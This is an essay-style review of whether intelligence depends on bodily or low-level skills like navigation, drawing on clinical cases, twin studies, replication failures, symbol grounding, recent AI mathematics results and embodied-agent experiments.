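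Even a reliable signal would not show that abstract thought depends on navigation. *A non-spatial account of place and grid cells based on clustering models* (Mok and Love, 2019) describes a computer model with no special machinery for navigation. The model groups similar inputs into clusters. An animal that roams a room visits all parts of the floor about equally often, so the clusters spread out evenly. The most even way to pack points on a flat surface is in triangles, like coins pushed together on a table. The same model groups concepts less regularly because people meet only some combinations of features. On this account, the brain uses one general way of learning for both places and ideas.

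The signal may also adjust too slowly to explain some behaviour. *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps* reports a grid-like signal that adjusted when the map changed, but more slowly than people's behaviour did. If people can use a new map before the signal has adjusted to it, they can't be relying on the signal alone.

### Getting lost at home

If abstract thought requires navigation skills, people who can't navigate should also have trouble reasoning. In the late 2000s Giuseppe Iaria and colleagues described a Canadian woman who had been getting lost since childhood despite having no brain injury, and named the condition developmental topographical disorientation. According to *Behavioural and cognitive mechanisms of Developmental Topographical Disorientation*, people with the condition get lost every day in their own neighbourhood or in a building where they have worked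 for years, and some get lost at home. Their general intelligence is in the normal range.

*Where am I?* reports that Iaria and Jason Barton found 120 people in Canada with the same condition as the woman. They can often recognise landmarks but can't form a mental map that connects them, even in familiar places. Someone with the condition might know the bakery and the church by sight but not know which way to turn at the bakery to reach the church.

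The way researchers define the condition partly explains why these people have normal intelligence, since someone with wider mental difficulties would get a different diagnosis. *Always Getting Lost* (van der Ham and Claessen, 2025) also notes that the condition still has no clear clinical definition. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often poor navigation goes with poor reasoning, but they are still good evidence that a person can have normal intelligence without being able to find the way home.

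Studying people with early damage to the hippocampus can help test whether intelligence depends on that brain region as well as on navigation skills. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people with such damage, in at least one case from birth. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* reports that each hippocampus was 43% to 61% of normal size, and notes that losing about 40% of its volume may mean that nearly all its neurons are gone. The three had severe difficulty remembering events, but *Slowly learned but not forgotten* reports that they had reached normal levels of intelligence, literacy and general knowledge.

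One of them, whom researchers call Jon, has a hippocampus about half the normal size on each side of the brain. According to *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology*, he stayed at an ordinary school until he was 18 and had a verbal IQ of 108. His scores were normal on tests of language, perception and planning, but his memory makes working life difficult. He had a job as a gardener's assistant. *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia* describes how children with this kind of damage can get lost in familiar surroundings and depend heavily on family and teachers.

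This is strong evidence that someone can learn facts and reason normally with a badly damaged hippocampus. It is weaker evidence about the mapping system as a whole, because the three patients' scans showed no damage to the surrounding cortex, which contains grid cells. Some hippocampal tissue also survived and may still have functioned. The patients may have needed more repetition than other people to learn the same facts, so their normal knowledge doesn't show that they learned normally.

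### Shared genes are not a prerequisite

Across the whole population, people who are good at spatial tasks also tend to be good at other kinds of reasoning. Twin studies can show how much of the overlap comes from shared genes. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people. If a trait correlates more strongly in identical twins, genes probably contribute to it, and a rough estimate of the genetic share of the variation is

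2 × (correlation in identical twins − correlation in fraternal twins).

For example, correlations of 0.70 and 0.38 would give 0.64, or 64%. The method assumes that both kinds of twins have equally similar surroundings.

*Evidence for a unitary structure of spatial cognition beyond general intelligence* describes a study in which 2,660 twins aged 19 to 22 took six navigation tests in a virtual world and ten tests with objects and shapes, such as mentally rotating an object. Navigation was 64% heritable. Results on all 16 tests correlated well enough for the researchers to combine them into a single score for spatial ability, which was 84% heritable. Of that heritability, 45% was independent of general intelligence. Genes shared with general intelligence therefore account for about 46% of the differences in spatial ability, and separate genetic effects for about 38%.

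*Why do spatial abilities predict mathematical performance?* reports a correlation of 0.43 between spatial ability and mathematics in 12-year-old twins. Heritability was 27% for spatial ability and 43% for mathematics, and the correlation between the genetic influences on the two was 0.75. Genetic influences therefore account for √0.27 × √0.43 × 0.75, or about 0.26, of the 0.43 correlation, which is about 60%.

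These overlaps don't mean that children need spatial skills before they can learn mathematics. The same genes could affect both abilities directly, for instance by making neurons work better throughout the brain. If spatial ability were a strict prerequisite, nobody with very little of it would be good at mathematics. But with a correlation of 0.43, if both abilities follow a bell curve, about one in eight children in the bottom 2% for spatial ability would be above average in mathematics.

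### Does understanding a sentence involve the arm?

Supporters of embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on the body's systems for sensing and moving, say that a person understands a sentence about an action partly by simulating the action. In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak published an experiment that became some of the best-known evidence for this. *Spatial and Motor Aspects in the "Action-Sentence Compatibility Effect"* explains that participants judged whether sentences made sense and answered by moving a hand towards or away from the body. They were faster when the direction of the movement matched the sentence. For example, "You opened the drawer" describes a pull, so people should answer faster when they move the hand towards themselves. The result also held for abstract sentences.

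Other researchers had trouble repeating the result, so Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021) ran a large test, reported in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*. They published their plan beforehand, which prevented them from choosing an analysis to get the result they wanted. Both Glenberg and Kaschak took part. According to *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, 18 laboratories tested over 1,000 people, enough to detect even a small effect, and the average effect was close to zero.

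Defenders of the effect point out that the results in almost every laboratory had two peaks, one for faster responses when the movement matched the sentence and one for slower responses. If half the people are 50 milliseconds faster and half are 50 milliseconds slower, the average is zero even though the sentence affected everyone. The procedure was also complicated, because participants had to listen to the sentence, decide whether to respond and watch for a signal showing which way to move. These points are reasonable, but a theory that allows an effect in either direction is much harder to refute than the original one.

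Even a reliable effect would not have shown that people need their motor system to understand language. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* distinguishes between simulations that are necessary for understanding, those that help without being necessary, and those that do neither. For example, a person might imagine pulling a drawer after already understanding the sentence about it. The failed replication removes one piece of evidence that the body contributes to understanding, but the body may still contribute in some tasks. Children who have never pulled a drawer are a better test of whether that contribution is necessary, and Zappa's group understood grammar about as well as other children their age.

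### Other senses, evolved brains and teachers

All these people lacked some low-level skills but had others. The children with spinal muscular atrophy could see and hear, and 15 of the 22 in Zappa's study used powered wheelchairs, so they could control where they went, like the babies in the experiment on heights. Saunderson could walk around and feel the shapes of things. People who get lost at home can see the room they are in. Even if no single skill is necessary for intelligence, a person may still need some of them.

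Helen Keller, whom Turing mentioned, became deaf and blind at 19 months but later earned a university degree and wrote books. Marie Heurtin, who was born deaf and blind in France in 1885, learned to communicate through signs made in her hand and to read Braille. But both women had a sense of touch and could move around and handle objects, and their teachers began with familiar things. Keller first understood what words were when her teacher spelled "water" into one of her hands while water ran over the other.

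People without a skill also inherit brains that evolved in ancestors who had it. A blind person's ancestors had sight for hundreds of millions of years, which may have left the brain with useful ways of representing space that don't require working eyes. A machine would have to get these from its designers or its training. So even a person who had never moved or seen anything would be only partial evidence of what a machine can do without a body.

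Human teachers matter too, especially on the inherited reading, which allows a system to rely on the low-level skills of those it learned from. Blind people learn about colour from a language that sighted people developed, and nearly all children who can't walk have parents who can. In H. G. Wells's story *The Country of the Blind*, everyone in an isolated valley has been blind for generations. Such a community would probably know nothing about colour but could still do arithmetic. It would test whether intelligence needs teachers who can see, but not whether it needs teachers who can move and touch.

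No human case could show whether a child can become intelligent without ever sensing anything or controlling any movement. Such a child would have no way to learn from a teacher or answer a question, so nobody could find out whether the child could think.

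## How far have AI systems got without bodies?

A language model can answer questions without a body, unlike a child who can never sense or control anything. By late 2026, these models had solved problems that the best human experts had failed to solve, though people played some part in each result.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann posed the most famous problem in mathematics in 1859. It concerns the zeta function,

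ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …,

which carries information about prime numbers because it also equals a product with one factor for each prime. The sum has a finite value only for some *s*, but mathematicians have a standard way of extending the function to other complex numbers. Riemann's hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function is zero only at points whose real part is 1/2.

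If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the count of primes up to any given number is close to its expected value, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion. The hypothesis implies that the standard estimate of this number is off by less than 1.1 million, and the actual error is about 38,000.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Volunteers confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis exactly as experts had already stated it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of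 mathematics. Several checking programs written by different people accepted every step. Sutherland (2026) adds in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Alpöge did much more than type in the question. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account. Alpöge decided to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From then on, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. His main example involves an older proof of a related result, which uses a tool whose equivalent for whole numbers is hard to find. Claude proposed imitating the tool with a long chain of theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. The chain would have √*X* links for a sum with *X*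 terms, so a sum of a million terms would need a thousand links.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also reports that this result, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. Torres (2026) writes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that it took months of work with Claude, while most of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October took a single prompt each.

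People have contributed to other results in different ways. Anthropic describes an earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in which Claude failed but found a lesser result. Claude wrote up that result and recommended that a human number theorist check it, which Alpöge and a colleague then did.

### A hypothesis that turned out to be false

The other major result, in October 2026, concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which consists of a panel of on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule specifies positions for three switches, and it holds if at least one of them is in its specified position. The task is to determine whether the switches can be set so that every rule holds. Ten switches have about 1,000 possible settings, and 300 switches have more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe.

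People had found shortcuts, but the time these shortcuts took still grew exponentially, like 2^(*δn*) for *n* switches and some fixed number *δ*. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that every method must take exponential time, a conjecture that became known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Many later results in computer science depend on this conjecture.

OpenAI's model refuted it with a method that runs in 2^(*o*(*n*)) time, meaning that the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of *n*. For example, a method that takes 2^(*n*/100) steps and one that takes 2^(√*n*) are equally fast for 10,000 switches, but for a million, the first takes 2^10,000 steps and the second takes 2^1,000.

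According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), after the model found the result, OpenAI asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead the work of understanding, checking and publishing it. He recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, so the team produced a clearer one before publication.

Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and says an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. The paper carries the label "Human understanding: some parts".

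The method has no practical use yet. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 switches or rules, far too many for any computer to store. The result is still good evidence about the model's reasoning, because most experts had believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis for over 25 years, and only repeating what people had written would have led to the opposite conclusion.

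### Fifty calculations in physics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. If the problems are typical of their kind, its true success rate is probably above 89%.

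In this test, people chose the questions, stated them precisely and worked out the answers beforehand, but the model did the calculations alone. It also found errors in some of the human solutions, so several of its answers that were first marked wrong turned out to be right. The model didn't have to decide which questions were worth asking or run an experiment.

### What is left of the strict reading?

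According to the strict reading, a system that can't perceive, move or find its way can't have high-level intelligence. These results are hard to reconcile with that, although the leading models also learn from images, which gives them some ability to perceive, and some can now control robots. A defender of the strict reading could also argue that the system that proved the Riemann hypothesis included Alpöge, who has a body, as well as Claude.

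DeepSeekMath-V2, an older and weaker model, is a cleaner case because it takes in only text. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in November 2025. It solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, although it could not see a diagram or push a block. These problems are much easier than proving the Riemann hypothesis, but very few people can solve five of them.

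Alpöge's role doesn't support the strict reading either. He contributed knowledge of number theory and a sense of which ideas to combine, but nothing in his account suggests that Claude needed him to see or handle anything. The core of Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm was developed without such a partner.

A machine can therefore do abstract reasoning of the highest quality without moving through the world. The strict reading could still be correct only if mathematics and theoretical physics are unrepresentative of the rest of high-level intelligence.

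### Is mathematics a fair sample?

AI companies publicise their successes, which can make them look more capable than they are. A company might, for example, try a thousand open problems and announce only the ten it solved. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says the Riemann hypothesis largely removes the worry about selective reporting, because for decades people had named it in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI.

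But mathematics may be an unusually favourable subject. Its problems can be stated completely in symbols, and a computer can check many of the answers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, suggests that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. For example, AI models might solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

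Evidence from outside mathematics gives this some support. AI agents have got much better at running simulated businesses, but the agent Luna was losing money running a real shop and forgot its own staff policy. The forgetting, though, looks more like a memory problem than a result of never having learned physical skills such as walking.

Philosophers have also compared the new proofs with earlier victories in games. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) asks whether AI might be about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, the victory turned out to be little evidence of general intelligence, because Deep Blue could only play chess. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, can do physics calculations, write software, translate and discuss history.

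Another doubt is whether a proof shows understanding. The mathematics educator Grant Sanderson (2026) says many mathematicians feel that proofs were always a stand-in for their real goal, human understanding. A person who proves a hard theorem can nearly always explain it. Torres reports that written versions of the argument for the Riemann hypothesis ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take nearly seven years to read at 100 pages a day. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's short description "reads like it was written by an insane person".

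Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, expects that extracting the proof's strategy will take some time. The delay is a loss for mathematicians, but it doesn't show that the reasoning was shallow, because nobody could find a proof of this length by trying steps at random. Even a 100-step proof with ten options at each step would have 10^100 possible routes.

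Some supporters of embodied cognition claim that even mathematics depends on the body, so it is less of a special case than it looks. George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez argued in *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000) that people build even advanced mathematics from bodily experiences such as collecting objects and moving along a path. If a mind needed such experiences of its own to do mathematics, DeepSeek's model should have failed.

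The results are therefore a fair test of whether abstract reasoning requires a body, but not of whether high-level intelligence as a whole does. They show that a system can be very successful at abstract reasoning without a body, but this is the kind of task where we would least expect to need one.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The best reply to these results is that the models learned from people who had bodies. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the problem behind this reply in his 1990 paper *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. If you know no Chinese and have only a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese, every word you look up leads only to more symbols you don't know. A skilled codebreaker might eventually make sense of them by drawing on another language and on experience of the world, but someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language would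 have neither.

Harnad thought a computer program that only manipulates symbols is in this position. Its output means something to us, but this meaning is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". His solution was to connect some symbols directly to the senses. The system would first learn to recognise horses and stripes by sight, and attach the words "horse" and "stripes" to them. It could then learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and recognise a zebra the first time it saw one.

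The number of words that need a direct connection to the world may be quite small. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2016), Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues treated dictionaries as networks in which each word points to the words it helps to define. They found that about 1% of the words are enough to define all the rest, directly or through other definitions. Someone who had learned those words through the senses could in principle learn the others from the dictionary, but a system with no grounded words could not learn what any word means this way.

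Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) applied a similar argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages of the people there. The octopus manages small talk, but when an islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, it can't help because it has never seen a bear or a stick. When Bender and Koller gave a similar request to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, its answers were useless.

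Current models can give sensible advice about bears, which refutes the prediction that a system trained on text would fail at reasoning about an unfamiliar physical situation. It doesn't refute Bender and Koller's whole argument, which was about meaning as well as useful answers.

### Borrowed grounding

Text can connect readers to things they have never encountered, because its writers have encountered them. People write that glasses break when they fall and that wet stone is slippery because they have seen these things happen. A model that learns to predict their sentences therefore picks up facts about glass and stone. According to Ma and Narayanan's summary, Mollo and Millière hold that the internal states of a text-only model can refer to things beyond language. Others think that real meaning can't come from text alone.

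Bakshi adds that an agent whose symbols have no connection to the shared world couldn't be a witness in court. A witness must report what she perceived, and courts are wary of hearsay because nobody can question the original observer. But nearly everything historians know about ancient Rome is hearsay in this sense, and they can still reason about it well. Second-hand knowledge is still knowledge, though it may be less reliable or leave things out.

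Borrowed grounding could explain how a model without a body can reason. But if a model can get what it needs from human texts, it doesn't need low-level skills itself, so this explanation is incompatible with the strict reading. It leaves only the inherited reading, that either the system or those it learned from must have had those skills.

The inherited reading is much harder to test, because every leading language model has learned from people. The most direct test would be a system that learned without human data. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia et al., 2024) describes a small step towards one, a program that started with only the axioms of a subject, such as arithmetic or group theory. It invented conjectures, tried to prove them, and learned from the results to produce harder ones and prove more of them. People chose the axioms, but the program had no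 human proofs to copy. It proved only elementary results, which don't rule out the inherited reading. If a program of this kind reached research level, that would be strong evidence against the inherited reading, at least for mathematics.

Another possible test is to train two models on equal amounts of text, one with descriptions of the physical world and one without. If mathematical reasoning draws on bodily knowledge picked up from text, the second model should be worse at mathematics as well as at questions about spilled water. If it is worse only at the questions about water, mathematical reasoning probably doesn't depend on that knowledge. Filtering the text would be difficult because even the most abstract writing uses bodily language, such as "grasping" an idea or one number being "higher" than another.

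### What models know about roses and kicking

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Xu and colleagues measured what models fail to learn from language. They used two collections of human ratings covering about 4,400 words. People had rated, for example, how pleasant a thing is, how strongly they experience it by smell or touch, and how much they use their hands or feet when dealing with it. Xu and colleagues asked language models from OpenAI and Google to rate the same words and compared their ratings with the human ones.

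The models matched people best on features that don't involve the senses or movement, such as how pleasant something is. They matched people less well on sensory features and least well on motor ones. Models also trained on images came closer to people on visual features.

One would expect this pattern if models get their grounding from text and text conveys some kinds of experience better than others. Anyone writing about roses can say that they smell sweet, but few people describe how their legs move when they kick a ball.

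The results don't show that the gap makes models reason badly. People blind from birth also agreed much less with sighted people about the colours of animals than about their shapes, yet blind people can reason well, even about light. Ratings are also an indirect measure, because a model could know how to kick a ball but use the scale from 0 to 5 differently from the people in the study.

The models that Xu and colleagues tested date from around 2023. Developers have since trained models on many more images and on video, so newer models' ratings of what things look like are probably closer to people's. Their motor ratings are less likely to have improved as much, since a video of a kick shows how the leg moves but not how hard the muscles work. If newer models still have this weakness, it can't be much of an obstacle to mathematics, because they have become far better at it.

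Language contains more information about the senses than one might expect. In 2024 Raja Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT models how similar pairs of colours, sounds and tastes are. They could reconstruct the colour wheel, in which red passes through orange to yellow and eventually back to red, from the answers alone. Surprisingly, the version of GPT-4 trained on images as well as text was not especially better at the visual comparisons. This fits poorly with Xu and colleagues' finding that images help, perhaps because the tasks differed.

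### Maps inside language models

Finding one's way is a low-level skill, but a model can learn where places are without going anywhere. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 models the names of tens of thousands of places. For each name they recorded the activity at one layer of the network, which is a list *h* of several thousand numbers. They then looked for fixed weights *w* and a constant *b* such that

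latitude ≈ *w* · *h* + *b*,

and did the same for longitude. If the model's activity had nothing to do with location, the formula would fail on places they hadn't used to find the weights. For places around the world, the largest model's formulas accounted for about 90% of the variation. They did much worse within New York City.

The map comes from patterns in what people write. In 2009 Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan showed that newspapers tend to mention nearby American cities in similar contexts, and that this pattern alone is enough to place the cities roughly on a map. Somebody had to travel between the cities or survey them before anyone could write about them, so this is a clear case of borrowed grounding.

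A simpler model shows that a map doesn't always require human experience. Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. One version learned from millions of games that a program generated by choosing random legal moves. The training data included neither a picture of the board nor the rules, but the network's internal activity came to record which squares held which pieces.

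When Li and colleagues changed this internal record, for instance by turning a black piece white, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. This is better evidence than Gurnee and Tegmark's formula, which shows that information about location is present but not that the model uses it. Othello has only 64 squares and perfectly regular rules, so the experiment is weak evidence that a network could learn about real places this way. But it shows that a network can learn spatial structure from data that no person wrote.

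### Two papers about the same agents

Two papers from January 2026 seem to contradict each other, partly because they define embodiment differently. Fellous and colleagues hypothesise that general intelligence requires embodiment, while Ma and Narayanan argue that it requires grounding but not embodiment. Fellous and colleagues call a system embodied, even a simulated one, if it gets input through sensors, acts on its surroundings, has a body with physical constraints, and keeps its identity over time. Ma and Narayanan define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world.

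| System | Embodied for Fellous and colleagues? | Embodied for Ma and Narayanan? |
|---|---|---|
| A walking robot | Yes | Yes |
| A simulated animal in a world with simulated physics | Yes | No |
| A language model that runs commands on a server | Probably not, since it has no body with physical constraints | No |

Both papers accept that a simulated animal could be intelligent and that an agent has to act and see the results. They disagree about models that run on servers, the kind of system that has made the recent progress in mathematics.

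Fellous and colleagues' main positive argument is that an agent can come to understand how a complex environment responds by exploring it, changing it and being changed by it. This experience gives the agent meaningful rewards and punishments, which help it adapt when conditions change. They say this "could provide" models with a natural path to such abilities. That is a good reason to think a body is useful, but a natural path need not be the only one, so the argument supports the practical reading better than their own hypothesis.

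Besides noting that language models have fixed weights, they point out that small changes to a task can make these models do badly when people would cope easily. Both weaknesses are real and may matter for general intelligence, but neither obviously comes from the lack of a body. A robot controlled by a network with fixed weights wouldn't keep learning either, and a program without a body could in principle update its weights every night.

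Ma and Narayanan illustrate their four properties of intelligence with different systems, such as language models for prediction and chess programs for learning from experience. A single system with all four properties across many subjects would be better evidence. Recent agents come closer to this, since they try actions and see what happens. Ma and Narayanan also count changes outside the system as learning, so an agent that writes useful notes to itself would count as learning even if its weights stayed fixed.

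The recent proofs also raise a difficulty for Ma and Narayanan's claim that intelligence requires grounding, which they define as giving symbols consistent values based on things outside the symbols. Suppose a program learns to prove theorems using only feedback from a checker such as Lean, which works entirely with symbols and accepts or rejects each attempt. If that feedback counts as grounding, grounding is very easy to get, and Harnad's problem hardly arises in mathematics. If it doesn't, a program might become very good at mathematics with no grounding at all, and Ma and Narayanan's claim would be too strong.

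Ma and Narayanan argue less convincingly about physical skill. Critics say that language can't convey what people learn through their bodies, such as how to keep a bicycle upright. Ma and Narayanan reply that digital data can be as rich as the senses. They cite the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, according to which samples taken at more than twice a signal's highest frequency are enough to reconstruct it perfectly. But the theorem is only useful for signals that somebody has recorded, and hardly anyone has recorded what a cyclist's muscles and sense of balance are doing. Ma and Narayanan concede that experience through a body may be the only feasible way to acquire physical intuition, though they maintain that intelligence doesn't require it.

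## Does practice in an environment make AI systems better at reasoning?

Researchers could directly test the practical reading, that low-level skills are the best place to start, by training two systems with the same amount of computing power. One would learn to get around a simulated world before it learned to reason, and the other would start with reasoning.

The best-known experiments each cover only half of this test. Some train systems from scratch in a simulated world but test only movement, navigation or foraging. Others test reasoning, but in language models that learned from human text before any low-level practice.

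### Bodies that make learning easier

In *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) evolved simulated creatures with a round head and up to ten limbs. Each creature began life with an untrained neural network and had five million steps to learn its task by reinforcement learning. The creatures then competed in groups of four, and each winner produced a child that had a slightly different body and inherited nothing its parent had learned.

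Gupta and colleagues evolved simulated creatures in three worlds. One was flat, one had hills, steps and rubble, and the third had the same rough ground plus a box that the creatures had to push to a target. The researchers then took the ten best bodies from each world, gave them untrained networks and trained them on eight new tasks, such as climbing a slope or moving a ball. Bodies from the box-pushing world did better than bodies from flat ground on seven of the eight. The gap was wider when the creatures had only one million training steps, so these bodies also made learning faster.

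Learning also sped up over the generations. Within ten generations, the best creatures took half as long to reach a fixed standard, although selection depended only on their final performance. Evolution favoured stable, energy-efficient bodies, and a stable body is easier to control. This is a version of the Baldwin effect, in which natural selection favours inherited changes that make a useful skill quicker to learn.

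Learning can also speed up evolution. In *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* (2021), robots that practised after "birth" needed eight generations to reach a speed that took 21 without practice. Practice takes computing time, so the total saving is proportionally smaller than the saving in generations.

All of Gupta and colleagues' tests involved movement, and even among those the benefits were fairly specific. Bodies that evolved on rough ground without a box to move beat the flat-ground bodies on five of six tests of agility and stability, but were no better at handling objects, such as moving a ball. There is therefore little reason to expect them to have an advantage in algebra.

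### Blind agents that make maps

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Wijmans, Savva and colleagues trained agents to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The agents could not see, hear or feel the walls, and received only their own location and the target's, relative to their starting point. At each step they could move 25 centimetres, turn ten degrees or stop. Their networks had no component designed for making maps.

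The agents reached the target 95% of the time in houses they had never visited. Wijmans and colleagues scored how direct each route was by dividing the length of the shortest route by the length of the route taken, with failed trips counted as zero. The agents averaged 63%. A simple program that heads for the target and follows any wall it hits averaged 46%, even though the researchers told it which way to turn at each wall. An agent with a depth camera averaged 83%.

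The agents almost never succeeded without memory, and they performed better the more steps it covered, up to about 1,000. Wijmans and colleagues could reconstruct a map of the open floor from an agent's memory. They also copied the memory of an agent that had finished a trip into a second agent, which then did far better on the same trip and skipped the first agent's detours.

A system can acquire something like a map just by practising navigation, if the practice is varied. An agent trained in a single house memorised the shortest routes, and it succeeded every time in that house but never in a new one.

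The blind agents' ability to map houses in memory would matter for reasoning if the same memory could also organise ideas, as some neuroscientists think the brain's mapping system does. The experiment didn't test this, because the agents had only houses to map.

### Evolution in a larger world

In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025), Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues at Harvard's Kempner Institute let populations of more than 60,000 agents compete on a grid of about a million squares. Unlike the digital organisms of Tierra and Avida, which lived in a computer's memory, these agents lived in a simulated landscape, where they had to find water, energy and biomass, the material for building offspring. An agent with enough of these could make a slightly mutated copy of itself. Agents did not learn during their lives, and nobody gave them a goal or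 a reward.

Some of the worlds were part sea and part beach. Early agents that wandered onto the beach often failed to find their way back, died and left their biomass there. This moved food from sea to land, and the population shrank. Agents with a built-in compass could avoid this decline by evolving to walk inland, eat and return to the water. The size of the world affected how reliably they did so.

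| World, in squares | Agents at the start | Runs where inland foraging evolved | Runs where the population died out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 1024 × 1024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Agents without a compass evolved inland foraging in only one of 20 runs. In a larger set of runs, the extinction rate was about 25 times higher in worlds of 128 × 128 squares than in worlds of 512 × 512.

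Starting with more agents made no clear difference. In a 256 × 256 world, populations that began with 128 or 8,192 agents soon reached a similar size because food was limited. Bejjani and colleagues also compared 64 small worlds with four large ones that had the same total area and total starting population. Inland foraging evolved in all four large worlds but was unreliable in the small ones. A large population produces more mutations and is harder to wipe out. A successful variant also takes longer to spread across a large world, so more alternatives survive in the meantime.

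These results are better evidence about tenacity than about reasoning, because the agents had no memory and could only react to what they sensed at that moment. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) reports that Aaron Walsman, who led the study, hopes larger simulations will produce behaviour like that of octopuses or birds. Walsman does not yet know whether that would take a huge world or just a well-designed one.

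### Learning from simulated housework

*Language Models Meet World Models* (Xiang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) trained language models on written records of activity in VirtualHome, a simulated household. In some records, a search program had worked out how to do a chore, such as setting the table. In others, simulated people wandered around and moved things at random. Without acting in the simulation themselves, the language models learned to write plans for chores and to answer questions about the records, such as how many objects were on a table or which rooms an apple had passed through.

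After the training, GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, counted objects with 67% accuracy, up from 30%. Its score for tracking objects rose from 34 to 99 out of 100. Human judges thought 62% of its plans for chores would work, up from 24%. Its general language ability stayed about the same.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from practice on the same kinds of question. Xiang and colleagues trained a smaller model, GPT-Neo, on all the material except object tracking. It scored 30 on tracking, compared with 31 before this training and 86 after training on all the material. The other questions were about the same simulated house, but learning from them didn't help it track objects. Counting was an exception, since GPT-Neo counted slightly better when counting was left out of its training. Some of GPT-J's other scores fell, including a drop from 40% to 26% on questions that require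 combining two facts from a story.

GPT-J's counting accuracy depended heavily on the training method. Ordinary retraining on the household records lowered it to 16%, while training only a small set of added weights raised it to 64%. Adding a penalty for disturbing what the model already knew brought it to 67%.

Xiang and colleagues did not train a comparison group for equally long on something unrelated to houses. ChatGPT, then a much larger model, scored 66% on counting without the house-based training, so a model could reach the same level in another way.

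### From Snake to mathematics

*Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested a much bigger jump, from simple arcade games to mathematics. The starting model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts text and images. In Snake, the model saw a board with two snakes and had to name the best and worst next moves. In Rotation, it saw two pictures of an object and had to decide whether the object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. It wrote out its reasoning before each answer, and earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for using the required format. It practised on 36,000 examples of each game.

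Xie and colleagues then tested it on three sets of mathematics problems with images. They also trained several variants on Snake alone to find out which parts of the training mattered.

| Extra training | Average score in mathematics (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 47.7 |
| Snake and Rotation | 50.6 |
| Mathematics problems (a model called MM-Eureka) | 50.1 |
| Snake | 49.4 |
| Snake, described in text without a picture | 48.5 |
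| Snake, naming only the best move | 48.2 |
| Snake, without hints on how to reason | 48.0 |
| Snake, with random moves marked as correct | 47.5 |
| Snake, by imitating answers instead of earning rewards | 38.0 |

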